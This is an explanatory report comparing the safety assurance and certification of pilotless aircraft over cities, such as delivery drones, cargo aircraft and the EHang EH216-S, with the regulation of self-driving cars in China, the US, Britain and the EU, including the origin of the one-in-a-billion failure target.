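# Safety assurance of autonomous aircraft over populated areas, compared with self-driving cars

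## What flies over cities without a pilot, and who is at risk

Aircraft with no pilot on board range from drones of a few kilograms that lower groceries into back gardens to freighters weighing several tonnes, and a handful carry passengers. Operators increasingly want to fly all of them over cities, where their customers live. An aircraft that fails there can kill people who have nothing to do with the flight, so regulators ask for safety assurance, the planned work that gives justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe. Companies that run self-driving cars face a similar demand, but they tend to rely more on their cars' record in service, while aviation relies mainly on showing safety before flight.

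### The aircraft

Small delivery drones are the most familiar pilotless aircraft over cities. They weigh from a few kilograms to a few tens of kilograms and make short trips from a shop or warehouse to a customer's home. Wing, Alphabet's drone company, delivers for Walmart in Dallas-Fort Worth and Houston. In June 2026 it announced seven more metropolitan areas, including Philadelphia and the San Francisco Bay Area, in a press release published by sUAS News as *Wing and Walmart name seven new markets for drone delivery service* (2026). As of September, Amazon's Prime Air flew from 11 sites in 10 US metropolitan areas (Sleightholm, *Amazon Plans Major Expansion of Prime Air Drone Delivery in 2026*, 2026). ABC News' *Amazon will expand drone delivery to 500 US cities and towns* (2026) reported in August that the company plans to reach nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of the year.

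The next largest are cargo aircraft supervised by people on the ground. Several are ordinary aeroplanes with new equipment. Joby Aviation flew an automated Cessna Grand Caravan, a single-engine utility plane, across the United States while an operator on the ground monitored it. Reliable Robotics flew its own Caravan in Albuquerque with the remote pilot in Mountain View, California. Both aircraft had a safety pilot on board, although Joby says that its pilot made no control inputs on the eastbound crossing. In late August 2026 the helicopter operator Bristow flew Elroy Air's Chaparral, a hybrid-electric freighter that takes off vertically, in Louisiana with nobody aboard, according to AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026). Chinese aircraft of this kind can be heavier. *AutoFlight Flies Five eVTOLs in Autonomous Mixed-Weight Formation* (Comoglio, 2026) describes a five-ton aircraft and four two-ton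 ones flying more than 133 km together in 47 minutes.

An eVTOL is an electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically, and companies have designed many of them as air taxis. Most of the American designs closest to service, including Joby's, have a seat for a pilot, but China's EHang and the American company Wisk build aircraft without one. EHang's two-seat EH216-S already has Chinese approval and has carried invited passengers. Wisk is testing its Generation 6 aircraft at an airport in Hollister, California, where it has opened a purpose-built landing site (Comoglio, 2026, *Wisk Aero Opens eVTOL Vertiport at Hollister Airport*). At the start of December 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not issued a type certificate for any eVTOL, with or without a pilot. A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design, which the maker needs before aircraft of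 that design enter ordinary service.

### No pilot aboard, automated, autonomous

Company announcements use these words almost interchangeably, which causes a good deal of confusion about what anyone has shown to be safe.

An unmanned aircraft may still have a remote pilot. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, counts any aircraft that operates without a pilot on board as unmanned, whether somebody flies it remotely or it flies itself. China's rules for the EH216-S treat the aircraft, the ground control station and the data links between them as one system and provide for a remote crew, according to *Special Conditions for EHang EH216-S Unmanned Aircraft System* (2022), which China presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation body.

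An automated aircraft, which regulators call "automatic", carries out instructions written beforehand. For a delivery drone on a pre-programmed route, an engineer sets a list of points, with a height and speed for each, and the drone flies from one to the next. A reviewer can check the list against a map, but the list won't account for a crane put up on the route afterwards. For that reason, EASA's *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020) treats it as essential that a remote pilot can step in when something unforeseen happens.

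EASA describes an autonomous drone as one that uses artificial intelligence to cope with unforeseen situations without a pilot. For example, a landing-site detector uses a neural network to judge from a downward-facing camera's images whether the ground below is clear and flat enough to land on. Developers train the network on many labelled images until its answers are mostly right, rather than writing the rules it applies. A reviewer therefore has no list of rules to check and needs another reason to trust the network's answers on new images.

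Learned software does not by itself make an aircraft autonomous, however. If the detector only highlights a patch of ground on a remote pilot's screen, and the pilot decides, the flight is still automatic. If the same detector steers the aircraft and nobody can intervene, the flight is autonomous under the Hong Kong Civil Aviation Department's *Guidelines and Permission for Small Unmanned Aircraft Operations* (2026), which adds to EASA's wording the condition that the remote pilot cannot intervene. That condition is also met when a drone loses its radio link and flies home by itself, but the UK CAA's *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions* does not count a pre-programmed return home after a lost link as autonomous operation, because the drone is still following instructions written in advance.

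By these definitions, the Caravans above are automated, although the trade press calls them autonomous. The distinction matters in law. European rules exclude autonomous drones from the lowest-risk category of flights because its checks are too light for them, and Hong Kong bans autonomous operation of the drones its circular covers, which work from automatic docking stations.

The degree of supervision also varies. One person watching one aircraft can follow everything it does, but one person watching twenty probably reacts only to alarms. Delivery companies need something like the second arrangement to make money. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of a series of American workshops, listed this arrangement among the unsolved problems of urban flight. At that time, there was no route to approval in US airspace for a few remote pilots to fly many aircraft.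 Hong Kong's circular still limits a remote pilot to one drone at a time on flights within sight of the pilot or an observer.

### Who can come to harm

People aboard the aircraft or working on the flight are first parties, though some writers put paying passengers in a separate second group. Third parties are people at risk who are neither aboard nor involved in the operation, such as pedestrians below the flight path and people in other aircraft. A two-kilogram drone that would do little damage to a roof could bring down a helicopter.

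Hong Kong treats a person as involved in a drone flight only if they know about the flight and understand the risks. The venue manager or crew must also have put reasonable safeguards in place for that person, and the crew must be able to expect them to follow its instructions. Everyone else is uninvolved. A customer who walks out to collect a coffee she ordered by drone knows about the flight, but she would probably fail this test because nobody has briefed her, and her neighbour would certainly fail it.

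The balance between these groups shifts with the type of aircraft. A delivery drone has no first parties aboard, so nearly all the danger is to people below and people in other aircraft. The same is true of an uncrewed freighter, except that several tonnes may come down. The EH216-S must weigh less than 650 kg at take-off under its Chinese rules, but it has two people inside, and most failures that threaten somebody on the street threaten them first. Work done to keep those passengers alive therefore gives third parties some protection too. People below an aircraft with nobody aboard don't have that protection, so regulators have to demand safety on their behalf, since they did not choose to take part in the flight and mostly get nothing from it.

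One way to protect people on the ground is to keep aircraft away from them. Hong Kong tells remote pilots to avoid flying over uninvolved people where possible, and otherwise to keep the time overhead short. It also bars docking stations from residential or crowded areas unless the operator can justify an exception. A company that delivers to homes can only partly follow this approach.

Cars also put both their passengers and the people around them, in other vehicles, on bicycles and on foot, at risk. The people outside a car have at least some chance of seeing it coming.

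### Stopping and falling

A car's simplest response to trouble is to stop. From 50 km/h, hard braking on a dry road takes about two seconds and 14 metres, and the car then stays where it is without further help from its software. An aircraft has to keep producing lift to stay in the air. If a multirotor drone loses all power at 90 metres, roughly the ceiling that Hong Kong sets for flights covered by its circular, it would reach the ground in a little over four seconds at about 150 km/h without air resistance, though drag slows a light drone considerably.

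Rivera and Dietrich (2020) compare how road vehicles and aircraft can respond to uncertainty in *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems*, an opinion essay for a helicopter magazine. A road vehicle that cannot interpret its surroundings can stop or pull over. An aircraft in the same situation has to find somewhere to land, and many eVTOLs use so much energy hovering that waiting in the air is a poor option. Over farmland it can often land in a field, but in a city the nearest surface is usually a roof, a road, or a park with people in it.

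The backup for a car's driving computer can be fairly crude, as long as it can brake and perhaps steer to the kerb, but the backup for an aircraft's flight computer must be able to fly the aircraft. In an example from Rivera and Dietrich, a vision system can no longer confirm that an unprepared landing area is safe, so a simpler system takes over and uses ordinary navigation aids to reach a known helipad or runway. That works only if a helipad or runway is within reach and the motors still turn. The usual protection against motor failure is to have spare motors. The EH216-S has 16 rotors so that it can keep flying after some of them fail, a company executive told 闫 (2026) in *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL*.

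After most failures, a car can quickly come to an acceptably safe stop, while an aircraft over a city may be minutes from an acceptably safe landing. The difference can be overstated, since a winged freighter such as the Caravan can glide for some distance after its engine quits, and a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new hazard.

In another respect the car has the harder job, because it must recognise other vehicles, traffic lights and road markings that vary from town to town, and respond to unpredictable pedestrians and animals. A busy junction can present dozens of these in a minute. An aircraft in cruise meets few objects, mainly birds, drones and other aircraft. Rivera and Dietrich conclude that a safe autonomous car is in many respects harder to build than a safe autonomous aircraft, and that certifying the aircraft's software is the far greater challenge on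 the aviation side.

The sky over a city is mostly empty, but aircraft can approach each other quickly. Two aircraft flying head-on at 130 km/h, the top speed of the EH216-S, close a gap of one kilometre in about 14 seconds. During take-off and landing in a city, an aircraft is also close to cables, cranes and people, and a delivery drone descends at a different address each time.

Evidence about safety accumulates faster for self-driving cars than for autonomous aircraft because cars meet many more situations per hour. A car's weaknesses therefore tend to show up early, while an aircraft can fly for a long time without meeting a situation it can't handle.

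### Accidents per hour, per mile and per flight

An accident count is a poor measure of risk unless it is divided by exposure, meaning the hours, miles or flights during which an accident could have happened. A comparison can reverse depending on which of the three is used.

Suppose two fleets each fly 1,000 hours and each have one accident. The first makes 83-mile, 47-minute freight runs like AutoFlight's. The second gives four-mile, six-minute sightseeing rides.

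| One accident in every … | Freight runs | Sightseeing rides |
|---|---|---|
| hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| miles | 105,000 | 40,000 |
| flights | 1,280 | 10,000 |

The fleets are equally safe per hour, but the freight fleet looks more than twice as safe per mile, and the sightseeing fleet looks nearly eight times as safe per flight. All three figures are correct, but they suit different purposes. Aviation engineers generally use the rate per hour, which suits equipment that fails with running time. Self-driving companies usually publish the rate per mile, which suits a traveller choosing between two ways of making the same journey. A rate per flight makes sense where most of the danger is in take-off and landing, as it is for many aircraft, because a long flight has no more take-offs than a short one.

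Converting between rates requires the average speed or length of a flight, which operators do not always publish. A Chinese business newspaper's account of EHang's results, *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引* (吴, 2026), reports the company's figure of nearly 100,000 safe flights for the EH216 series but gives no hours or distance, so a reader cannot tell whether the aircraft have flown for 5,000 hours or 20,000.

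A pedestrian's risk depends on how many aircraft pass over her street and on the chance that each one comes down there, so none of the three rates quite measures it. If an operator doubles its flights and its accident rate stays constant, her risk doubles.

### Before use and in use

Accident rates measure the safety of aircraft and cars already in use. The alternative is to show that a vehicle is safe before use, by analysing its design, checking how engineers built it and testing it under controlled conditions.

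The EH216-S's operator in Hefei has every certificate that Chinese law requires, yet in August 2026 it was flying invited guests on a fixed sightseeing loop and selling no tickets to the public. Jiang Chuanjin, a director of the operator, explained in 大皖新闻's *活力中国调研行|科幻成真！合肥骆岗公园“空中飞的”开展商业化试运行* (2026) that the airworthiness certificate shows that the product meets its design specification. He said that safe operation also depends on staff, surroundings and management, and that the company needs a period of trial running to check those.

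Each approach partly covers the other's weakness. Evidence gathered before use protects people from the first flight onward, but Topcu and colleagues stress that an assurance argument holds only for the environment and faults its makers had in mind. Evidence from use can reveal problems that nobody foresaw, but people bear the risk while it accumulates, which happens slowly for rare accidents. Regulators combine the two. Under the FAA programme in which the Chaparral flew, manufacturers carry out real missions before their aircraft have type certificates, and the agency will use the lessons to write its rules, according to AIN.

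Regulators ask for most of their evidence before an aircraft enters use. This includes legal approvals, numerical safety targets, calculations of the risk to people below, failure analysis, and the arguments that learned software requires. Testing happens both before and during use, since a test flight over a real city is already a small amount of use. Accident rates and crash investigations come only afterwards, and they are the one check on whether the earlier work was right.

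## Who must approve the vehicle, and what they ask to see

A company that wants to sell rides in a new kind of aircraft normally needs four approvals: for the design, the factory, each aircraft and the business that flies it. Aviation authorities use this sequence for both airliners and light aeroplanes, and one pilotless air taxi in China has received all four approvals. In the United States, a self-driving car can carry passengers without federal approval of its design. Car makers in Britain and the European Union go through a process much closer to the aviation sequence. The US government proposes to exempt small drones from much of the aviation sequence.

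### From application to first passenger

The maker first applies for a type certificate. The authority and the maker then agree on the certification basis, the list of rules the design must meet. For an ordinary aeroplane, most of these rules come directly from published standards for its class.

Most of those rules specify a result but not how to demonstrate it. For each rule, the maker therefore proposes a means of compliance, which is the test, calculation or inspection that will show that the aircraft meets the rule. The authority decides whether to accept the proposal. On the EH216-S, for example, a fire in one battery must not cut off the power from another. A maker might propose setting a cell alight in one battery and recording the temperature and voltage of the battery next to it. The authority might accept that or ask for a test with full batteries, inside the real airframe, on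 a hot day. Much of the serious argument about safety happens at this stage, and the public seldom sees it.

Next the maker builds a prototype, and inspectors compare it with the drawings, because testing an aircraft that differs from the design would reveal little about the design. The maker runs the agreed tests, and the authority's staff watch or repeat some of them. When the authority has accepted a demonstration for every rule on the list, it issues the type certificate with a data sheet, which records the certification basis and the aircraft's operating limits.

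The type certificate covers only the design. A production certificate confirms that the factory can consistently build aircraft to that design, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches it. An operator's certificate covers the company, including its training, maintenance and emergency procedures. The authority can suspend any of these certificates if later evidence shows it is no longer justified. They do not guarantee safety, and the Boeing 737 MAX held every approval it needed when two of the aircraft crashed.

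The sequence assumes that rules already exist for the kind of aircraft being approved. Where they don't, the authority writes special conditions, which are rules for one design or one unusual feature of it, intended to give the same level of safety as the ordinary rules. In 2007 the FAA wrote some for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries, which its existing standards did not properly cover. In January 2013 batteries on two 787s failed and overheated, and the FAA grounded the American fleet. An authority has to write special conditions when it has the least experience of what it is regulating. The battery conditions covered only one component of the 787, but those for a pilotless air taxi have to cover practically the whole aircraft, because the ordinary standards assume a pilot's seat with controls and instruments within reach.

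### The EH216-S in China

EHang applied to the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) for a type certificate for the EH216-S on 28 December 2020, according to CAAC's *Type Certificate Data Sheet* (2023). CAAC accepted the application on 19 January 2021. In its paper for ICAO, China acknowledged that no airworthiness standards for passenger-carrying unmanned aircraft existed anywhere. CAAC issued special conditions for the EH216-S on 9 February 2022.

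By then EHang had already shown the aircraft in public, in 2019, as Avionics reported. The special conditions describe it closely, including how it steers by changing the speed of its rotors, and rules written around an existing aircraft are unlikely to exclude its basic layout. The conditions do not require a parachute or an ability to glide, for example, so safety depends on keeping enough of the rotors turning.

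CAAC therefore required that any catastrophic failure condition, meaning one expected to cause multiple deaths or the loss of the aircraft, be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single failure. Less severe failures may be somewhat more likely. CAAC's conditions do not define these terms numerically, although American and European engineers usually do. EHang also had to examine each propulsion unit separately and show that its failure would not require the remote crew to act immediately. This requirement is sensible because a crew on the ground cannot feel the aircraft lurch and may be watching another screen.

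The aircraft must also be able to operate without its crew, so flight control must not depend on the data links. The links must have backups, and if EHang uses commercial mobile networks, the backup must run on a different company's network. If every link drops, the aircraft must keep flying, handle any situation that arises, and reconnect by itself. In normal flight it follows a plan that the crew has chosen. The crew can take manual control, but the system must keep their commands within the aircraft's safe limits.

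For passengers, CAAC asks for a voice link that either side can open, a fire extinguisher within reach, and doors that open from inside and outside. It mentions people on the ground only in passing, in clauses about moving parts and about batteries after an emergency landing. It protects them mostly indirectly, by requiring that the aircraft stay in the air and that no likely failure carry it outside its intended area. The clause on avoiding collisions covers conflicts in general, but the hazards it lists are terrain, obstacles, bad weather and other unmanned aircraft, and don't include piloted aircraft.

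These conditions are public, but most of what EHang did to meet them is not. CAAC left the means of compliance to be approved later. An EHang press release, reposted as AAM International's *EHang Obtains Type Certificate for EH216-S* (2023), describes these means as tailored to the aircraft's features, but neither EHang nor CAAC has published them. The data sheet identifies the approved design by a document number. Outsiders can learn that the aircraft has 16 motors and that CAAC was satisfied with them, but not how many motors EHang switched off in flight, in what wind or with how much weight aboard. Western authorities also keep applicants' test reports confidential, but EASA has published the means of compliance it accepts for eVTOLs, so anyone can see how hard the tests are.

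*Airworthiness Certification Process*, a timeline on EHang's website, lists the dates of the intermediate steps. CAAC formed a certification team in April 2021 and signed the certification plan with EHang in September 2022. Formal compliance work began the following month, the last test flights ended in August 2023, and CAAC issued the type certificate on 12 October 2023. Agreeing on what EHang had to demonstrate therefore took 20 months from acceptance of the application, and the compliance work took about another year.

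eVTOL News points out that CAAC issued a normal certificate, as opposed to a restricted one or a mere permit to fly, but attached operating restrictions strict enough that they might get in the way of commercial use. EHang's explanation, in a release reposted as 50skyshades' *EHang continues to promote operations and commercial deployment of EH216-S*, is that authorities customarily restrict a new aircraft at first and lift the restrictions in stages.

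CAAC then issued the remaining certificates. In December 2023 it granted an airworthiness certificate to an aircraft from EHang's plant in Yunfu, and in March 2024 it issued the production certificate. In March 2025 it issued the first operator's certificates for pilotless passenger aircraft, to an EHang company in Guangzhou and to Hey Airlines, its joint venture in Hefei. The Guangzhou government announced that holders could provide paid passenger services in approved areas and that the public would be able to buy tickets.

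In August 2026 the public still could not buy tickets. According to 吴, ticket sales need a further approval, and EHang's founder and chief executive, Hu Huazhi, told investors that a serious accident in late June had delayed it. The accident involved a piloted light aircraft and had nothing to do with EHang. *监管收紧致载人业务前景不明 亿航撤回6亿元年营收指引* (2026), a report by the Chinese business magazine 财新网, says that regulators have been more cautious since the end of June and that approvals have slowed across the industry. EHang withdrew its revenue forecast of 600 million yuan for the year. Aviation Week's *EHang Exports Sandbox Model To Vietnam Amid China Delay* calls the delay indefinite.

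The four certificates turned out to be necessary but not sufficient for opening to the public. The two sites have run trial flights for about a year and a half, with more than 5,000 in Hefei by September according to 闫, so CAAC has a service record to review as well as the certification file. The delay is harder to defend as a safety judgement about the EH216-S, because an unrelated crash provides no new information about that aircraft. It may still be reasonable if the regulator doubts its own oversight.

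### Pilotless passengers in the US and Europe

Wisk is the American company furthest along in this process. It has applied to the FAA for approval of its Generation 6 aircraft, the first candidate for US certification as an autonomous passenger aircraft. The aircraft made its first flight in Hollister, with a vertical take-off, a hover and some stabilised manoeuvres, according to Australian Flying's *Wisk Completes First Flight of Generation 6 Autonomous eVTOL* (2026). Wisk's tests of automated landing are still at an early stage. AIN's *Wisk Opens Vertiport for Autonomous eVTOL Testing* (2026) cites a city filing under which a piloted helicopter carrying the sensors will use the new landing site first, and Generation 6 aircraft will make hover tests there in phases until early 2028. Archer, which makes piloted air taxis, expects to complete its purchase of Wisk from Boeing by the end of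 2026.

Legally, Wisk's position resembles EHang's in 2021. US rules let the FAA treat a novel aircraft as a special class and assemble a certification basis for it from existing standards plus whatever else it judges necessary. The FAA published such criteria for Joby's and Archer's piloted aircraft in 2024. A pilotless aircraft needs further criteria, because requirements for what the pilot must see and do have to be replaced with requirements for software and a ground crew. The FAA's 2024 operating rules for air taxis are also written for aircraft with a pilot on board, and its draft design standards for landing sites, released in October 2026, postpone guidance on pilotless aircraft until after further research.

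The European Union sorts drone flights into three categories by risk. The lowest, "open", needs no prior authorisation. In the middle category, "specific", the operator assesses the risk of its own flights, usually with a method called SORA, and the national authority uses that assessment to decide whether to authorise them. Flights that carry people fall into the highest category, "certified", which works much like ordinary aviation, with a type certificate, a certified operator and a licensed remote pilot. EASA published a special condition for small eVTOLs in 2019, but the makers that have used it, such as Volocopter, planned to put a pilot on board. The operating rules the EU adopted in 2024 also cover only aircraft with a pilot on board. EASA has not certified any pilotless passenger aircraft.

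A Chinese type certificate is not automatically valid in other countries. Another country's authority may validate it, which means accepting some or all of CAAC's findings instead of repeating the work. EHang has started a "Fast Track" scheme to help foreign authorities do this in months rather than years. Sri Lanka was the first country to join, and the company hopes for a commercial operating certificate in Thailand during 2026, according to 吴. An authority that validates the certificate relies on evidence that outsiders have not seen, so how well it can judge the aircraft depends heavily on how much of the file CAAC and EHang share with it in private.

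### Drones beyond the pilot's sight

Regulators ask for less from delivery drones, which carry no passengers. Under the ordinary US rules for small drones, the pilot or an observer must keep the aircraft in sight, which no delivery business can do at scale. Companies such as Wing therefore fly under exemptions and waivers that the FAA grants one applicant at a time. On 7 August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, for routine flights beyond visual line of sight by drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg), at or below 400 feet.

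The FAA proposed two kinds of approval for operators. A permit would suit smaller businesses and be quick to obtain. It would let a delivery company fly at most 100 drones, each weighing up to 55 pounds (25 kg). A certificate would allow larger operations but would require a formal safety management system and a training programme, and the FAA would examine the company more closely before issuing it.

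The proposal would also set stricter requirements for flights over more crowded areas, using a grid of estimated population to divide the country into five density categories. Permit holders could not fly over areas in the densest categories. These rules address the risk to people on the ground much more directly than the special conditions for the EH216-S do. But a grid of where people usually are will miss a street festival, so the FAA would also ban flights over large open-air gatherings.

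The greatest departure from aviation practice is that the drone itself would need neither a type certificate nor an airworthiness certificate. Instead, its maker would test it against technical standards that industry committees had written and the FAA had accepted, then send the agency a declaration that the design complies. Only a drone with an accepted declaration could fly under Part 108. The FAA has used a similar arrangement for light sport aircraft since 2004. It is faster because a maker can change a propeller without reopening a certification project that might take longer than the product stays on sale. The drawbacks are that the FAA would not routinely check the work behind a maker's declaration, and that the committees that write the standards include the makers.

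Most of the public dispute has been about collisions with other aircraft. Many light aircraft do not broadcast their position electronically. Under the proposal, their pilots would in some circumstances have to give way to drones, reversing the usual expectation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The exceptions include flights to and from airports, busy controlled airspace and the areas in the highest density category. AOPA, the association of American private pilots, wants the FAA to keep the existing right-of-way rules and to require every drone covered by the proposal to detect and avoid all other aircraft, including those that do not broadcast. Pilots have a fair point, since they are unlikely to spot a small drone in time to give way. In January 2026 the FAA reopened this part of the proposal for comment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits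 federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and piloted aircraft.

On 10 July 2026, the FAA sent its final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations. Its substance was not public, so every detail above could have changed (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The FAA missed Congress's 7 December deadline for the rule, which was still under review the next morning (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Operators who now hold waivers are waiting to learn how they would move to the new system.

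### Self-driving cars in the United States

Under a 1966 federal law, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards, and American car makers certify that their own vehicles meet them. NHTSA buys and tests some cars but does not approve vehicles before sale. In that respect, a delivery drone under Part 108 would face a stricter process than a robotaxi, because the FAA would have to accept the drone maker's declaration of compliance before anyone could use the drone.

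The federal standards cover such things as brakes, lights and crash protection, but not whether software can drive. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that do the whole driving task within set conditions, and a company can fit one to a car that already meets the standards without asking NHTSA. The standards become an obstacle only if the car lacks a part they assume, such as a steering wheel or brake pedal. The maker can apply for an exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year by showing, among other things, that the car is as safe overall as one that complies. An exemption is the closest equivalent in car law to a special condition, but it is weaker because NHTSA waives the old rule without having to write a new one for the software.

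NHTSA gets its evidence after the cars are on the road. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems, and it now requires reports of serious ones within five days. It can open an investigation and order a recall if it finds a safety defect, but companies usually issue one before being ordered to. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software of about 1,200 cars after some of them had hit gates and chains at low speed. The recall was a software update that the cars had already received, so none had to visit a garage. A company can correct a whole fleet this way within days, but members of the public may be present when a fault first appears.

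The states decide who may drive on their roads, and some set extra requirements for self-driving cars. In California, a company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test with a safety driver, another to test without one and a third to offer its cars to the public. To get the third, the company must define the operational design domain, the conditions of place, weather and speed in which the system is designed to work, and certify that it has tested the car in those conditions and considers it safe. The DMV reviews the application and can add restrictions, but it does not give the car its own driving test. To charge fares, the company also needs a permit from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

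California's permits matter most after an accident, because the state can suspend them. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits that month, while NHTSA had no permit to suspend. From July 2026, state law also lets police issue a notice of noncompliance to the maker when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Texas required no permit until it passed a law in 2025 requiring companies to obtain state authorisation for commercial driverless service, which they do largely by attesting that their cars meet a list of conditions.

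### Britain, the UN and the European Union

Outside the United States, governments generally approve a car model before anyone can sell it, a procedure called type approval. The maker submits a design and sample vehicles to a national authority, which has them tested and certifies the model. Extending type approval to driving software seemed natural, and the resulting regimes have much in common with aircraft certification.

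Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. A vehicle first needs ordinary type approval. The Secretary of State for Transport can then authorise it as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. This is judged against safety principles that the Act ties to the standard of a careful and competent human driver. A named company, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the vehicle drives for as long as it is in use. If nobody in the vehicle has the job of taking over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey, a role close to that of the certified operator in aviation. The Act also creates inspectors to investigate incidents and makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information. The government expects the full system to start in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it announced that it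 would allow small commercial services without a safety driver from spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme.

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rule for automated driving in 2020. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway, at up to 60 km/h originally and 130 km/h since an amendment. Countries that apply the regulation, which do not include the United States, recognise one another's approvals. The forum's experts then drafted a much wider regulation for automated driving systems in general, which they prepared for adoption in June 2026. It centres on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The approval authority audits the argument and the company's safety management, checks parts of the argument on a track and on the road, and receives reports once the cars are in use.

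The European Union already has a rule of this kind. Since 2022 a maker of fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles or robotaxis confined to set areas, can apply to a national authority for EU type approval. The authority examines the maker's safety concept, audits its management, tests the vehicle and requires reports once it is in service. Each member state still decides where the vehicle may run, much as an aircraft's routes depend on the operator's approval rather than the type certificate. The EU also limits each maker to 1,500 vehicles of a type per year, though the European Commission said in 2025 that it planned to relax this cap. Like the operating restrictions on the EH216-S, the cap also helps keep the number of people exposed small while there is little evidence.

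These regimes differ more in how much the authority itself examines before the public is exposed than in the kind of vehicle they cover, as the following table shows.

| Vehicle and place | Who checks before use | What they check | After entry into service |
|---|---|---|---|
| EH216-S, China | CAAC | Design against special conditions, factory, each aircraft, operator | Trial flights with guests, then a separate decision on ticket sales |
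| Pilotless air taxi, US | FAA | The same four things; no design approved yet | Incident reports, mandatory repairs, suspension |
| Pilotless air taxi, EU | EASA for the design, mainly national authorities for the rest | The same four things; no design approved yet | Incident reports, mandatory repairs, suspension |
| Delivery drone, US (proposed Part 108) | FAA | Maker's declaration; operator's permit or certificate | Operator and maker reports, withdrawal of approval |
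| Self-driving car, US federal law | The maker itself | Brakes, lights, crash protection; not driving ability | Crash reports, investigations, recalls |
| Self-driving car, California | DMV; Public Utilities Commission for fares | Company's certifications, operational design domain | Police notices, suspension of permits |
| Self-driving car, Britain (full system due 2027) | Type-approval authority, then Secretary of State | Vehicle, ability to drive safely and legally, responsible company, operator | Monitoring, incident inspectors, penalties |
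| Self-driving car, EU | National type-approval authority; member state for the area | Safety concept, management audit, tests | Maker's reports, withdrawal of approval |

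## How safe is required: numerical targets and public attitudes

CAAC's conditions for the EH216-S use the phrase "extremely improbable" without giving a number. Engineers in the United States and Europe take it to mean one in a billion per hour of flight. An aircraft flying day and night would need about 114,000 years to log a billion hours, so regulators could not have reached this figure by counting failures, and test flying cannot confirm it. They worked it out from an accident rate and two rough assumptions. Drone rules use a different kind of number, based on deaths on the ground. Rules for self-driving cars mostly describe the required safety in words.

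### One in a billion

The reasoning behind numerical safety targets for airliners began in the 1960s, when British regulators were deciding what safety to require of Concorde, according to an appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance for makers of airliners. Severe accidents then happened about once per million hours of flight. The regulators estimated that faults in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them, with weather, crews and everything else causing the rest. They wanted a new design to do no worse, so they allowed all its system failures together to cause at most one severe accident per ten million hours.

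That total was awkward to use, because a maker could not tell whether it had met the limit until it had analysed every system on the aircraft and added up the results. The regulators therefore assumed that an airliner has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

*System Design and Analysis*, guidance from EASA's predecessor, the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), repeats the derivation and acknowledges that the figure of a hundred catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft was assumed "arbitrarily". If a design has 300 such conditions and each only just meets its limit, the total risk is three times what the regulators intended.

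The FAA was using the same figure by 1974. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Lala, Landwehr and Meyer, 2020) describes how it came to apply to fly-by-wire, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. NASA was sponsoring research on airliners that would save fuel by being aerodynamically unstable and would need a computer to keep them flying. The FAA first proposed that the control system be as reliable as the wings, which never fall off, but engineers cannot design a system that never fails. In a one-page memo to NASA in May 1974, the FAA explained that it accepted analyses predicting a probability of one in a billion per hour for each failure condition that would prevent safe flight and landing. It added that the loss of every channel of a fly-by-wire system on one flight should be extremely improbable.

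The figure is the strictest on a scale based on the severity of the failure. The FAA allows a "hazardous" failure condition, which might kill a small number of people, about once in ten million hours, and a "major" one, which might injure some, about once in 100,000. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. A calculated probability of one in a billion does not satisfy the rule if experience shows that the failure can happen. The FAA also states that these values are not its goals for accident rates.

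The numerical targets apply to faults that follow a statistical pattern, such as a worn bearing or a dead circuit. The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA) left software out because nobody could estimate how many errors remained in a finished program. This is a serious gap for a pilotless aircraft, whose software does most of what a pilot would do, and regulators cover it with other kinds of evidence.

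### Small aeroplanes, and air taxis over cities

The FAA used the same calculation for light aircraft, with different inputs. According to its *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011), single-engine aeroplanes under 6,000 pounds (2,700 kg) had about one fatal accident per 10,000 hours in poor visibility, and systems again accounted for about a tenth of these. Because simple aeroplanes have fewer ways to fail, the agency assumed ten catastrophic conditions instead of a hundred, which gave a limit of one in a million per hour for each. The limits for larger and more complex small aeroplanes are one in ten million, one in 100 million and, for commuter aircraft, one in a billion.

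Classes of aircraft with worse safety records have looser targets. That is tolerable for a private pilot who knows the risks of light aircraft, but it makes little sense for people on the ground, who are no more likely to survive being hit by a Cessna than by a part falling from an airliner.

EASA departed from this approach for eVTOLs. Its *Special Condition for small-category VTOL-capable aircraft* (2024) requires any such aircraft intended to fly over a congested area, or to carry paying passengers anywhere, to meet the standards of "Category Enhanced". This category sets a limit of one in a billion for each catastrophic failure condition, whether the aircraft has one passenger seat or nine. The limit for an ordinary two-seat aeroplane flying over the same city is a thousand times looser.

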